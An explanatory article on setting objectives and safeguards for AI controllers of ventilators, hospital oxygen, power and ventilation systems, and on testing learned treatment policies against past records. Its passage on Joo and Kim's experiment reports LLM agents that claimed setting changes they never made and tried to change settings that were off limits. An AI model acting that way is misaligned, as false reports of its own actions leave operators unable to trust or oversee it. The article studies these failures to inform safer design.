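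However, the budget only limits an average across patients. A policy that keeps plateau pressure above the limit for 1% of all patient-hours could put every patient above it for a few minutes, or keep one patient in a hundred above it throughout. The designer can add separate budgets for groups at risk, or combine the budget with a hard bound. With recorded data, the time above the limit is also an estimate, subject to the same errors as the reward.

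As a last limit, Yousuf and colleagues have clinicians accept or reject each of IntelliLung's suggestions. This catches recommendations that look wrong at the bedside, but clinicians would have little reason to reject settings that each look reasonable, even if together they keep a patient on the ventilator for a few extra days.

### A checklist for a ventilator reward

- Write next to each term the loss it stands for, and list the losses that no term covers, with the person who will watch for each.
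- Calculate each term for a patient who is improving and one who is getting worse. Do this on the code as well as the written formula.
- Rank at least five complete courses: quick recovery, slow recovery, survival after the counting period ends, early death and late death. Use the real weights, step length and discount.
- Check whether an extra hour on the ventilator can ever add to the total, and whether dying can ever save points.
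- Convert the discount into hours, and compare it with how long the harms take to appear.
- Work out how much shorter ventilation would have to be to make up for one extra death. Show the figure to clinicians and former patients before training.
- Remove any term that the agent can satisfy just by choosing a normal-looking setting.
- Confirm that the records include patients who died and patients who needed the ventilator for longer than the counting period.
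- If clinicians' past care scores badly, find out what they were taking into account. If it scores well, check whether the reward has copied a habit.
- For every hard limit, describe a patient whom it would harm, and name who can override it and how quickly.
- Repeat the ranking after any change to a weight, a limit or the discount.

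## Setting objectives for shared oxygen, power and building systems

Unlike a ventilator's controller, the controllers for a hospital's shared oxygen, electricity and clean air supplies don't measure the patients they serve. An oxygen pipeline controller measures pressure and flow, so it can't distinguish 60 litres a minute going to one patient who would die without it from the same flow going to ten who would hardly notice a short gap. Designers also tend to score shared systems on totals and averages, which change little when a few people are seriously harmed. The most likely error is therefore an objective with the wrong scope.

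Patients on a shared system also affect each other. If every bed has an automatic oxygen loop, each loop raises FiO2 to keep its own patient in range, but none measures how this affects pressure at the far end of the pipe.

### How oxygen reaches the bed

HSSIB's *Oxygen issues during the COVID-19 pandemic*, an official English safety investigation, describes the usual hospital oxygen system. An insulated pressure vessel stores liquid oxygen, vaporisers turn it into gas, a control panel regulates the flow into the building, and pipes carry it to the wards. Alarm panels warn of problems with the supply. Some hospitals make their own oxygen with concentrators, which filter nitrogen out of air and stop working when the power fails. Both kinds of hospital need a reserve, usually cylinders.

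The pipes also limit how much oxygen can reach patients. Many English hospitals have a radial layout, which gives each outlet one route to the source instead of the two that a ring main provides, so heavy use early in the pipe lowers the pressure further along. The English design standard is also based on modest demand. It allows a high dependency unit with seven beds 37 litres a minute in total (10 for one bed and 6 for three-quarters of the others), but one patient on high-flow nasal oxygen may need more than 60 litres a minute.

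An English hospital trust ran into these limits in autumn 2020. In the spring it had calculated that its high dependency unit could receive 145 litres of oxygen a minute, and it expected to treat COVID-19 patients with ventilators using about 15 litres each. That flow would supply nine such patients, but only two on high-flow oxygen at 60 litres. By autumn, doctors were using high-flow oxygen much more. One night, the oxygen saturation of two patients in the unit fell. When engineers tested the pipeline two days later, the pressure dropped from 4.2 to 3.1 bar in about 10 seconds. Yet total demand had never exceeded 56% of the system's capacity, so an objective based on total capacity would have shown ample spare supply.

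Both patients recovered, and HSSIB could not establish that low pressure had caused the fall. The pressure alarms did not sound that night but did during the test, so the fall may have had another cause. The trust still had to divert patients to other hospitals and cancel at least 40 operations.

National officials had already changed the objective for individual patients to protect the supply. In April 2020 they lowered the standard SpO2 target for adults in English hospitals from 94–98% to 92–96%, and let hospitals consider 90–94% if oxygen flow was short. This was a reasonable way to share oxygen in an emergency, but it left a smaller safety margin for patients whose probes read too high, a more common problem among Black patients.

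### Saving energy, purchases and wear

Suppose a hospital gives an optimiser control of its oxygen plant and tells it to minimise one of three costs.

To save energy, the optimiser would run the concentrators as little as possible and hold pipeline pressure just above the alarm threshold. To save on purchases, it would let the tank run low before ordering, so that each delivery filled a nearly empty tank. To reduce wear, it would avoid starting the standby equipment, even for tests. Each of these saves money on ordinary days by reducing the safety margin that patients need when something goes wrong, so the optimiser will look successful if the hospital judges it on a few ordinary months.

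### What 99.95% availability can hide

The hospital might respond by adding a requirement for reliability. The obvious measure is average availability, the share of time that outlets have flow. With *N* outlets over a period *T*, and *d*ᵢ the time that outlet *i* is without flow:

$$A = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i}{N\,T}$$

Take a hospital with 200 outlets, ten of which lose flow for 15 minutes one day:

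$$A = 1 - \frac{10 \times 15}{200 \times 1440} = 99.95\%$$

If 10 of a hospital's 200 oxygen outlets lost flow for 15 minutes and nothing else went wrong all year, average availability across the outlets would round to 99.9999%. Yet 15 minutes without oxygen can kill a patient who depends on it. The score would be the same if all 200 outlets lost flow for 45 seconds each, which most patients would survive.

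The table compares four rules on these two interruptions.

| Rule | Ten outlets lose 15 minutes | All 200 lose 45 seconds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average availability of at least 99.9% | Passes | Passes | Ignores who loses oxygen and for how long |
| Worst case: no outlet off for more than 2 minutes | Fails | Passes | Treats an empty bed like a ventilated patient |
| Per patient: no one off for longer than they can tolerate | Fails if any of the ten depends on oxygen | Fails if anyone cannot tolerate 45 seconds | Needs up-to-date information from the wards |
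| Priority: supply the most dependent patients first | Passes only if the ten were the least dependent | Fails if a less dependent patient could have gone without instead | Does not say how much shortage is acceptable |

A per-patient limit comes closest to what matters, but the pipeline controller has no data on patients. Wards would have to report which beds hold oxygen-dependent patients, and the controller should treat any bed without current information as holding one. If wards can't keep this information current, a worst-case limit is safer.

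Priority rules apply when the limits can no longer be met. The hospital has to make an ethical choice beforehand about which patients to supply first. Starting with those who would be harmed soonest can give a different order from starting with those most likely to survive. The plant may not be able to carry out either order, because a valve typically controls a whole area rather than a single bed. Staff may therefore have to move patients, as the English trust did.

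All the limits in the table are also flawed because the controller breaks them only once patients are already without oxygen. The designer should therefore also set limits on the margin, such as a minimum pressure at the furthest outlet and enough stock to last a minimum number of hours at the highest recent demand. The optimiser can then save money within those limits.

### Three supply failures in 2021

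Officials blamed the following failures on a leak, poor planning and inaction, not on AI. The failures still show how much harm a controller of this equipment could do.

In April 2021, a tank leaked at a hospital in Nashik, India, and oxygen to the wards stopped for 30 minutes, according to Gaon Connection. Deccan Herald reported 22 deaths and quoted the state health minister, who cited a preliminary report of a leak between the tank and the wards. A hospital that lost all its oxygen for 30 minutes once a year would still average 99.994% availability.

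In March 2021, the intensive care unit of a hospital in Salt, Jordan, lost oxygen for around an hour and ten patients died. Husseini (2022), in *Prison terms upheld for 5 top health officials*, reports that prosecutors found the defendants had not taken proper precautions, and that an appeal court upheld three-year sentences for five of them. South China Morning Post's *Jordan jails health officials over Covid-19 oxygen deaths* adds that staff failed to act after the oxygen ran out. An alert is therefore only part of a safeguard, and the hospital also has to specify who must respond and how quickly.

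The failure at Chamarajanagar, a district hospital in southern India, is the most useful for someone writing an objective, because it began with stock control. ThePrint's *O2 shortage led to 36 deaths at Chamarajanagara hospital* (2021) reports that a committee appointed by the state's High Court attributed 36 deaths to a lack of oxygen on the night of 2 May 2021. According to The News Minute's *Justice Michael D'Cunha panel submits report to CM on Chamarajanagar Covid deaths*, the committee found that the hospital had relied too heavily on a new liquid oxygen tank and had sharply cut its refills of large cylinders. The Quint reports that the tank should have lasted 40 hours but ran out in less than 30. Another panel, under a different judge, reported to the state government in December 2025, so the committee's account may not be final.

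An optimiser set to minimise purchases could make the same mistake. Suppose it orders oxygen when 12 hours of stock remain, assuming that a full tank lasts 40 hours and a delivery takes 10. If patients use oxygen fast enough to empty a full tank in 30 hours, the remaining stock will last only 9 hours and run out an hour before the tanker arrives. Cylinders would cover the gap, but they would seem an unnecessary expense in an ordinary month.

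The committee recommended that every hospital keep at least 24 hours of oxygen in stock and display its balance in real time. This minimum works well as a hard limit, provided the hospital calculates it from peak rather than average use. The committee also reported signs that someone had tampered with the oxygen supply registers. A controller should measure the tank directly, since a paper record may be wrong when the stock is lowest.

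### Power cuts and patients at home

When demand for electricity exceeds supply, grid operators may cut off some customers to prevent a wider collapse, which is called load shedding. Hospitals generally have backup generators, but people who use a ventilator, an oxygen concentrator or a dialysis machine at home often have no more than a battery, and they share a power line with neighbours who don't need such equipment.

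Minimising unserved energy, the electricity that customers would have used if they had stayed connected, is a natural objective, but it does not distinguish one long power cut from several short ones. Suppose the grid is 2 megawatts short for six hours. The operator could cut off one district for all six hours, or six similar districts in turn for an hour each. Both options leave 12 megawatt-hours unserved, so they score the same. But a patient whose ventilator battery lasts four hours would get through a one-hour cut and could die in a six-hour one.

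Rotating the cuts is not always safer, because it reaches six times as many homes, including those with flat or missing batteries. The better choice depends on where the patients live and how long their batteries last, and electricity meters record neither. Changing the weights slightly won't help much, because a concentrator that draws 300 watts accounts for 1.8 kilowatt-hours over six hours, or 0.015% of the unserved energy in this example.

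The designer of a power controller can limit how long any home with life-supporting equipment goes without power, and set that limit below the shortest battery life. Some utilities keep registers of these homes, but they list only people who know about the register and sign up. A controller that treats every unregistered home as safe will make its worst mistakes among people who are isolated or newly discharged from hospital. Public warnings before a cut, and a phone line that can get a home reconnected, would protect some of the people missing from the register.

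### Ventilation that saves energy

The documented uses of AI to run hospital buildings involve ventilation. R-Zero's *Stanford Medicine Children's Health cuts HVAC energy 30%*, the vendor's own account, describes a system in the administrative wings of a children's hospital. The system reduces airflow when a space empties and restores it when people return. R-Zero reports that airflow fell by 72% and comfort scores did not change. A hospital in Seville uses a Siemens building platform with AI-based applications for energy, security and ventilation. Motion and Mechatronics' *Spanish hospital cuts operational costs by 35 percent with Siemens AI-based tech* (2025) reports a 35% saving in the operating costs of the equipment analysed.

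These figures measure energy, money and comfort. Administrative wings are a sensible place to start, because offices that sit empty at night carry little risk of infection. Wards and waiting rooms are different. The standard way to estimate airborne infection there is the Wells–Riley equation:

$$P = 1 - e^{-Iqpt/Q}$$

*P* is the probability that a person in the room becomes infected, *I* the number of infectious people, *q* the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, *p* the volume of air a person breathes per hour, *t* the time spent in the room, and *Q* the flow of clean air. Suppose one infectious patient gives off 10 doses an hour, and another patient sits in the same room for four hours, breathing half a cubic metre an hour. With 300 cubic metres of clean air an hour, the second patient's risk is about 6%. Cutting the airflow by 72% raises it to about 21%. The equation assumes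 evenly mixed air, so it understates the risk to someone sitting close to the infectious patient.

The air in an empty room can still be infectious. At six air changes an hour, ventilation takes about 46 minutes to remove 99% of the airborne contamination left by an infectious patient. With 72% less airflow, it takes nearly three hours. A controller that cuts the flow as soon as a waiting room empties could expose the next person who comes in. The designer can require the system to clear the air before reducing the flow, and can exclude isolation rooms and operating theatres from these reductions, because pressure differences between rooms keep contaminated air out of clean areas.

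None of this would show up in people's comfort, because they can't feel infectious particles in the air. Infections also appear days later, often on another ward or after the patient has gone home, so the building's data alone can't be used to link them to the ventilation. If a hospital extends such a system to clinical areas, its infection control team should set a minimum airflow for each type of room.

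Much of the writing about AI in hospital plant concerns what it could do. *AI-powered sustainability*, from ASHE, a society for hospital engineers, describes how AI could adjust heating and ventilation to occupancy, weather and load, but this is a proposal, not evidence of use. The oxygen and grid optimisers in the examples above are hypothetical.

### Objectives written in words

In the newest experiments, the controller is an agent built on a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, and its objective includes a written instruction. Staff can then state an aim without designing a formula, but they can leave things out of an instruction as easily as out of a reward.

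In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested such agents on a real plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In each run, they told an agent to bring the chamber's humidity or temperature into a target band and let it adjust one setting. Fixed software checked each command against a list of permitted settings, an allowed range and limits on the size and speed of changes. The agents reached the band in 12 of 14 runs.

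The software refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen tried to change a setting that was off limits for that run, and most of the others would have exceeded the limit on total change. Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setting they could use or what its limits were, so the refusals were partly due to incomplete instructions. But eleven of the refused commands tried to change the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting along with the supply air. In a hospital, one chilled-water system may cool many areas, so an agent told to fix one room could disturb the others.

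The agents' reports were less reliable than their control of the equipment. In at least four runs, they reported changes to settings they had not made. In one of these, the agent issued no command for over three hours but reported five changes and cited readings to confirm four of them. Staff who relied on its messages would have believed that someone was dealing with the problem. A hospital should take its record of actions from the equipment, never from the agent.

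In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents make hourly decisions for a simulated insulin pump in 212 three-day tasks, with events such as missed meals, illness, sensor errors and leaks. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with 50% of the weight on keeping glucose between 72 and 144 mg/dL, 35% on avoiding readings below 70, and 15% on keeping glucose steady. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 73.5 and OpenAPS, an open-source controller that follows fixed rules, averaged 71.2. The other four language models scored lower than OpenAPS.

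Scores differed widely between cases, which the averages don't show. In one task, the sensor read too high and hid dangerously low glucose in a nine-year-old girl. The agent checked with a finger-prick meter, found 50 mg/dL where the sensor showed about 94, and gave sugar. It scored 72.8, compared with 48.5 for OpenAPS. An agent that can request a second measurement has an advantage over a control loop that relies on one sensor.

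In another task, the tube delivering a teenager's insulin kept leaking. The agent replaced it once, which worked, but when the leak came back, the agent attributed the high glucose to unreported food or changing insulin needs and kept adding insulin. It requested 60 doses in three days, and glucose was in range only 11% of the time, compared with 45% for OpenAPS. If someone had fixed the leak without telling the agent, the patient would have received the full amount of doses that the agent had raised to overcome the leak.

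The score can also rate dangerous glucose control too highly. A patient whose glucose stayed at exactly 400 mg/dL for three days, a level that could put a patient in hospital, would get no points for time in range but full marks for avoiding low glucose and for steadiness. The total would be 50, more than the 47.4 the agent earned in the leaking-tube case. Any clinician would rank this hypothetical course poorly, so it is worth checking how a score rates complete courses, even when the controller takes its instructions in words.

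Better information helped more than faster decisions. In a separate test with a leak, the hourly agent scored 55.2 with only device data and 98.4 when it also received meal records and written reports. Without those records and reports, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours raised the score only from 51.6 to 62.1. Li and colleagues ran each combination once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. For a shared system, this suggests giving wards an easy way to report problems to the person or AI running the plant.

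Hao, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *VentAgent* that combining conflicting aims into one reward for ventilator control is a mistake. In their system, separate language-model agents propose settings to protect the lungs, maintain oxygenation or correct acid balance, and a coordinator chooses between the proposals. The system did better than reinforcement learning and conventional control in a simulator with twenty types of patient. Clinicians can also question its written reasoning. But the coordinator still has to put one aim ahead of another, for example by placing pressure limits above correcting acidity when the lungs are stiff. These priorities now depend on instructions and the model's judgement instead of a formula, so nobody can calculate how many extra deaths they would allow for a given benefit.

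Several designs put a fixed check between the model and the equipment. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) sends each insulin dose through software that enforces that patient's limits. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, propose testing each action against rules or a simulation before the plant carries it out. These checks stop forbidden actions but don't catch an agent that does nothing for three hours, so they need another rule that returns control to conventional automation when a reading stays out of range for too long.

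The safe response to an unfamiliar fault also depends on the equipment. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports as a strength that the agents made an emergency stop or alerted an operator when something happened that their written procedure didn't cover. Stopping is usually right for a production line, but stopping an oxygen pipeline would deprive patients of oxygen, so the instruction has to specify what must keep running.

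### The December 2025 guidance

Government agencies have been more cautious than these researchers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and Australian and other partner agencies. It covers operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. It says predictive models are typically used near the equipment, to spot faults and forecast maintenance, while language models are typically used in business networks. Because language models can make things up, it says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The American Hospital Association (2025) recommended the guidance to hospitals for uses that include energy control, ventilation and life-safety systems.

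CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, to set thresholds for switching back to non-AI control, and to log the AI's actions separately from those of people and other machines. The Korean results support the advice on logging. Human involvement is harder to arrange because, as CISA and its partners warn, problems can escalate before operators notice them. In the English hospital, pressure fell by a quarter in 10 seconds, too fast for a person or an agent that decides every hour to react. Simple automatic equipment has to protect against such drops, while people can supervise slower decisions about stock, maintenance and where to place patients.

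The guidance is weaker on objectives. Its worked example is a fictional AI system that predicts failures in an industrial generator. The measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The only risk listed under that heading is replacing equipment too early, and the stakeholders are the operations team, maintenance staff and equipment owners. A hospital that copied this template for its standby generators would leave out the patients who need the power. The hospital should add the risk of a missed fault, count every failure to start on demand, and have someone from intensive care help approve the objective.

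## Testing a controller against past patient records

Before a hospital uses a learned policy, it needs some idea of how patients would fare under it. Trying the policy on patients would put them at risk, so developers estimate its score from the records of patients whom clinicians treated without it. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, and most of the evidence for learned ventilator policies comes from it.

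### Weighting the records

Some patients in the records got the treatment that the new policy would have chosen. Importance weighting counts those patients more heavily than the others.

Take 100 patients with the same readings and a choice of two ventilator settings, A and B. Clinicians gave A to 80 patients, of whom 60 survived, and B to 20, of whom 18 survived. The new policy would choose each setting half the time. Each patient's weight is the probability that the new policy would choose that patient's setting, divided by the probability that clinicians would. For A this is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and for B it is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, the estimated score is:

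$$\frac{60 \times 0.625 + 18 \times 2.5}{100} = 0.825$$

The estimate is that 82.5% of patients would survive under the new policy, compared with 78% under the clinicians.

When treatment involves several decisions, the weights for each decision multiply. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the general formula:

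$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

*N* is the number of patients, *R*ₙ the total reward for patient *n*, πₑ the policy under evaluation and π_b the clinicians' own policy.

Unequal weights make the evidence thinner than the number of patients suggests. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted patients would be as informative:

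$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

In the example, the effective sample size is 64, although there are 100 records. For a policy that always chose B, it would be 20, because the 80 patients on A would have a weight of zero.

### Why so few records match

Most learned policies always choose the same setting for a given state, so a record counts only if the clinicians made the policy's choice at every step. VentAI, for example, makes up to 18 decisions per patient, and its developers tested it on 2,443 episodes of ventilation from the database they trained it on. The table shows how many of those records would match the policy at every step if every patient had 18 decisions and agreement at one step did not affect agreement at the next.

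| Agreement at each decision | Chance of agreeing 18 times | Matching records out of 2,443 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 970 |
| 90% | 15% | 367 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 44 |
| 50% | 0.0004% | 0.01 |

The more a policy differs from existing care, the less evidence past records provide about it. This is why Prasad and colleagues got 8 patients' worth of evidence from 3,883 admissions.

The few records that match can also produce absurd scores. At 50% agreement, a full match has a weight of 2¹⁸, or 262,144. If only one of the 2,443 patients matched, and that patient survived, with survival scored as +100, the formula would give the policy a score of about 10,700 on a scale that stops at 100. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. The score would then be 100, which looks like perfect survival but comes from one patient. When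 Gottesman and colleagues tried unweighted estimators on sepsis records, the variance was many orders of magnitude larger than the range of possible scores. They consider this a reason to distrust the weighted versions too.

Frequent rewards help because an estimator can use a patient's record up to the point where the treatment given differs from what the controller would have chosen. An insulin controller, for example, gets a score at every glucose reading. Survival is known only at the end, so testing a controller with that reward requires records that match its choices over the whole course of treatment.

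Developers also have to estimate the clinicians' policy, since nobody records the probability that a doctor would choose a setting. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, warns that the quality of the evaluation depends critically on this estimate. Suppose clinicians choose a setting 20% of the time and the model estimates 25%. The weight is a fifth too small after one decision and about 55 times too small after 18 such decisions.

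### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need to match whole courses of treatment. It estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the new policy from then on. The estimate starts at zero everywhere. In each round *k*, the method calculates a target for every recorded step:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}\big(s_{t+1}, \pi_e(s_{t+1})\big)$$

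In each round, the method computes a target for every recorded step by adding the recorded reward to the discounted value, from the previous round, of what the new policy would do next. It then fits a new function *Q*ₖ that predicts these targets from the recorded states and actions with the smallest average squared error. The first round covers only the immediate reward, the second covers two steps, and further rounds carry the final outcome back to earlier decisions. The policy's score is the average value of its first action across patients' starting states.

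Suppose that in the records, 60% of moderately ill patients improved on setting B and 40% got worse. Among other patients who received the treatment the policy would choose next, 90% of those who were improving and 50% of those who were getting worse survived. The estimated survival rate under the policy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, which can be calculated even if no patient received both treatments in sequence.

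Joining records like this assumes that two patients in the same state have the same prospects, however they got there. If the state leaves out something important, the method may join the start of a difficult course of illness to the end of an easy one. It must also estimate the value of rarely taken actions from little data, and an error in one round becomes part of the next round's targets.

How patient states are defined can change the policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients' measurements into 100 groups, treated each group as a state and trained a policy. They then repeated the sorting and training with the same patients and algorithm, but started the sorting from different random points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

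### Reasons that never reach the record

Patient records often omit clinicians' reasons for choosing a treatment. If an unrecorded reason also affects the outcome, it is a confounder and will make the treatment look better or worse than it is.

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients with identical readings, half look exhausted to the nurse, who tells the doctor but doesn't write it down. The doctor gives more oxygen to most of the exhausted patients.

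| | High oxygen | Low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 10 of 20 die (50%) |
| Not exhausted | 1 of 20 dies (5%) | 8 of 80 die (10%) |
| What the record shows | 33 of 100 die (33%) | 18 of 100 die (18%) |

High oxygen reduces deaths in both groups, but in an evaluation based on the record, it would appear to nearly double them. The estimated mortality from giving everyone low oxygen would be 18%, when the true figure would be 30%. With a million similar records, the estimate would still be 18%, with a very narrow confidence interval.

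Gottesman and colleagues saw a related error in a learned sepsis policy, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. There were almost no untreated patients to compare them with, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried, above the treatment with known bad results.

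Analysts can adjust for anything they measured, and they can calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. The usual figure is the E-value. For a risk ratio *RR* above 1 (a ratio below 1 is inverted first), it is:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

*ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses OVISS, a study of more than 14,000 patients with septic shock. OVISS projected fewer deaths if a learned policy had decided when to start the drug vasopressin (odds ratio 0.81). Converting that to an approximate risk ratio gives an E-value of 1.46, which means an unrecorded factor could explain the whole benefit if it were associated with both the treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46. How ill a patient looks to an experienced nurse could easily be that strongly associated with both.

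### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known dispute over this kind of evidence concerns the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published in 2018. It sorts patients with sepsis into 750 states and recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, every four hours. Its reward is survival at 90 days. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave, and its estimated score was higher than theirs.

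Three of its authors had co-written the main warning about the method, the paper by Gottesman and colleagues, about six months earlier. That paper evaluated a similar policy on 19,275 sepsis patients, along with the clinicians' policy, random dosing and no treatment. The learned policy scored higher than the clinicians' policy on an estimator that relied partly on a model of the patients, but the advantage disappeared on an estimator that used no such model. The median estimates for all four policies were fairly close, so the test could not clearly distinguish a learned policy from random dosing.

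Jeter, Josef and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* (2019). They reported that in most runs of their own version of the model, a policy of giving neither fluids nor vasopressors scored higher than the clinicians. They also objected that the reward ignored short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure, and described a patient for whom their model's doses looked wrong.

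Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-treatment result was an artefact. They wrote that using weighted importance sampling to score a no-treatment policy discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest patients. They argued that this could not explain the AI Clinician's own score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give.

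That reply is only partly convincing. It shows that the AI Clinician is not simply biased toward withholding treatment, but not that the patients whose care matched its advice were as ill as the rest. The reply itself describes how the estimator can give a policy a higher score for matching healthier people. The reply's explanation also fits the disputed test poorly because, according to the reply, the 5,366 patients Jeter and colleagues used had all received both treatments. No complete record could therefore have matched a policy of giving neither, so the estimate must have relied on partial matches.

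Komorowski and colleagues also defended the policy as cautious, pointing out that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had taken the action it recommends. In the other 237, 5% or fewer had. Even if clinicians took the recommended action 5% of the time, they would take it at three consecutive decisions for only about one patient in 8,000, assuming the decisions were independent.

Another check used the model to simulate 2.5 million courses of treatment under the clinicians' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, and actual mortality was 22.5%. This is good evidence that the model reproduces the care it learned from, but it could still be wrong about treatments that no clinician gave.

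Komorowski and colleagues had a stronger case for their choice of reward. They chose survival because it "is what matters to patients", and several trials, including the ARDS Network's, had found that improving a short-term reading can worsen survival. They agreed that four-hour steps were coarse. They also wrote that the system was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device and needed prospective testing first, so the two sides largely agreed about whether it should be used yet.

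### What VentAI's score of 83 means

VentAI's developers scored treatment in reward points, with +100 for survival and −100 for death. They estimated a return of 83.3 for VentAI on records from the Boston hospital and 84.1 on a second database from hospitals across the United States, compared with 51.1 for clinicians.

Gottesman and colleagues give a rough way to convert such a score *V* to a mortality rate *m*, for a discount γ and an average course of *T* steps:

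$$V \approx \gamma^{T}(100 - 200\,m)$$

Without a discount, VentAI's score of 83.3 corresponds to a mortality of about 8% and the clinicians' 51.1 to about 24%. But with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the highest possible score for a full 72-hour course would be about 84, and 83.3 would mean that almost nobody died. VentAI's developers caution against reading an exact risk of death from the score.

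A fall in mortality from 24% to 8% would be nearly twice the reduction of about 9 percentage points that the ARDS Network trial achieved by halving the size of the breaths. VentAI's developers acknowledge that the effect is large and attribute it to continually adapting the settings to the patient. They note that it might be smaller with recent records, since their Boston data are from 2001 to 2012 and practice has improved. Confounding could also produce an effect of this size.

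The comparison with clinicians is unclear because the developers' results imply two different clinician scores. They report that their best policy scored 92.0 on the test records, which they call 40.9% better than the clinicians' 51.1 and 20.9% better than "observable clinician behavior". Both percentages are actually differences in points, so the second implies an observed clinician score of about 71, some 20 points above the figure used for the main comparison. If 71 is the right baseline, about 60% of the gap between 51.1 and 83.3 disappears.

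The figures for two individual patients are even harder to believe. The 46-year-old man with kidney disease and an 82-year-old man with fluid around the lungs both died, but the developers give VentAI's settings rewards of +96 and +98 for them. Without a discount, those rewards amount to a 1% or 2% risk of death. Nobody treated either man with those settings, and the ventilator alone is unlikely to have made so much difference.

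### VentPilot's extra ventilator-free days

The VentPilot study, in the *Journal of Intensive Care*, reports its main result in ventilator-free days instead of reward points. VentPilot learns from recorded treatment and from intensive-care doctors' preferences. According to Nonalgorithmic, 3,002 of the study's 4,296 adults supplied the development data. The developers then compared patients whose care closely resembled VentPilot's recommendations with patients whose care did not. The closer group had 5.0 more ventilator-free days among 283 patients at Seoul National University Hospital, and 3.1 more among 1,011 patients at the Mayo Clinic.

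Days are easier to interpret than points, but these figures are not treatment effects, because nobody assigned patients to receive VentPilot's settings. Clinicians may find it easier to give textbook settings to patients who are recovering well. Suppose those patients average 20 free days and the others average 8, whatever their settings. If patients who are recovering well make up 65% of the closely matching group and 40% of the rest, the closely matching group will average 3 more free days.

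VentPilot's developers weighted the patients to make the groups more alike. This would remove this error if the records captured everything that made a patient easy or difficult to treat, but the developers can't guarantee that they did. The specialists' preferences add another possible explanation, because care that resembles them may come from more experienced or better-staffed teams, who also do other things well.

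The size of the result is a reason for caution too, because a true gain of 5.0 days would be two and a half times the gain from smaller breaths in the ARDS Network trial. The estimate was smaller in the larger group of patients. This often happens when a first result is partly luck, though the two hospitals may differ in other ways.

VentPilot's developers separately used fitted Q-evaluation, which favoured their policy over the clinicians' decisions. That result is measured in units of the study's reward, so it does not confirm the 5.0-day figure. Nonalgorithmic reports that the developers call for further clinical evaluation of safety, usability and impact.

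### A test that shares the reward's mistake

Better statistics could fix many of these problems, but they cannot fix a badly chosen reward. Off-policy evaluation estimates how much reward a policy would earn, so if it uses the same reward as training, the evaluation cannot detect that the reward is wrong.

In the notation used for the insulin experiments, a perfect evaluation with unlimited records would give *J*(π, R̃), the policy's score on the proxy. Patients need a high *J*(π, *R*), the policy's score on the true aim. More records make the estimate of the proxy score more accurate, but they do not reduce the difference between the two scores. Testing at another hospital has the same limitation, because it shows whether the proxy score carries over to new patients but not whether a high proxy score means the policy serves the true aim.

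Random assignment doesn't correct for a misleading measure of success. In the ARDS Network trial, it kept clinicians' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment from biasing the comparison, but first-day oxygenation was still better in the patients given the more harmful ventilator breaths.

### Checks that can expose a wrong reward

**Outcomes outside the reward.** The importance weights depend only on the treatments, so an analyst can apply the same weights to any outcome in the records. In the example with settings A and B, suppose 12 of the 20 patients on B needed heavy sedation, compared with 16 of the 80 on A. A policy that always chose B would raise estimated survival from 78% to 90%, but it would also raise heavy sedation from 28% to 60%, which a reward based only on survival would not measure. Other outcomes worth scoring include new kidney failure, reinsertion of the breathing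 tube, and whether the patient went home.

Structured records don't contain everything that matters. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) derives its objective from clinicians' written notes, because meaningful outcomes are sparse, delayed and hard to specify. Notes could also supply outcomes for testing a controller, provided its training reward doesn't already use the notes.

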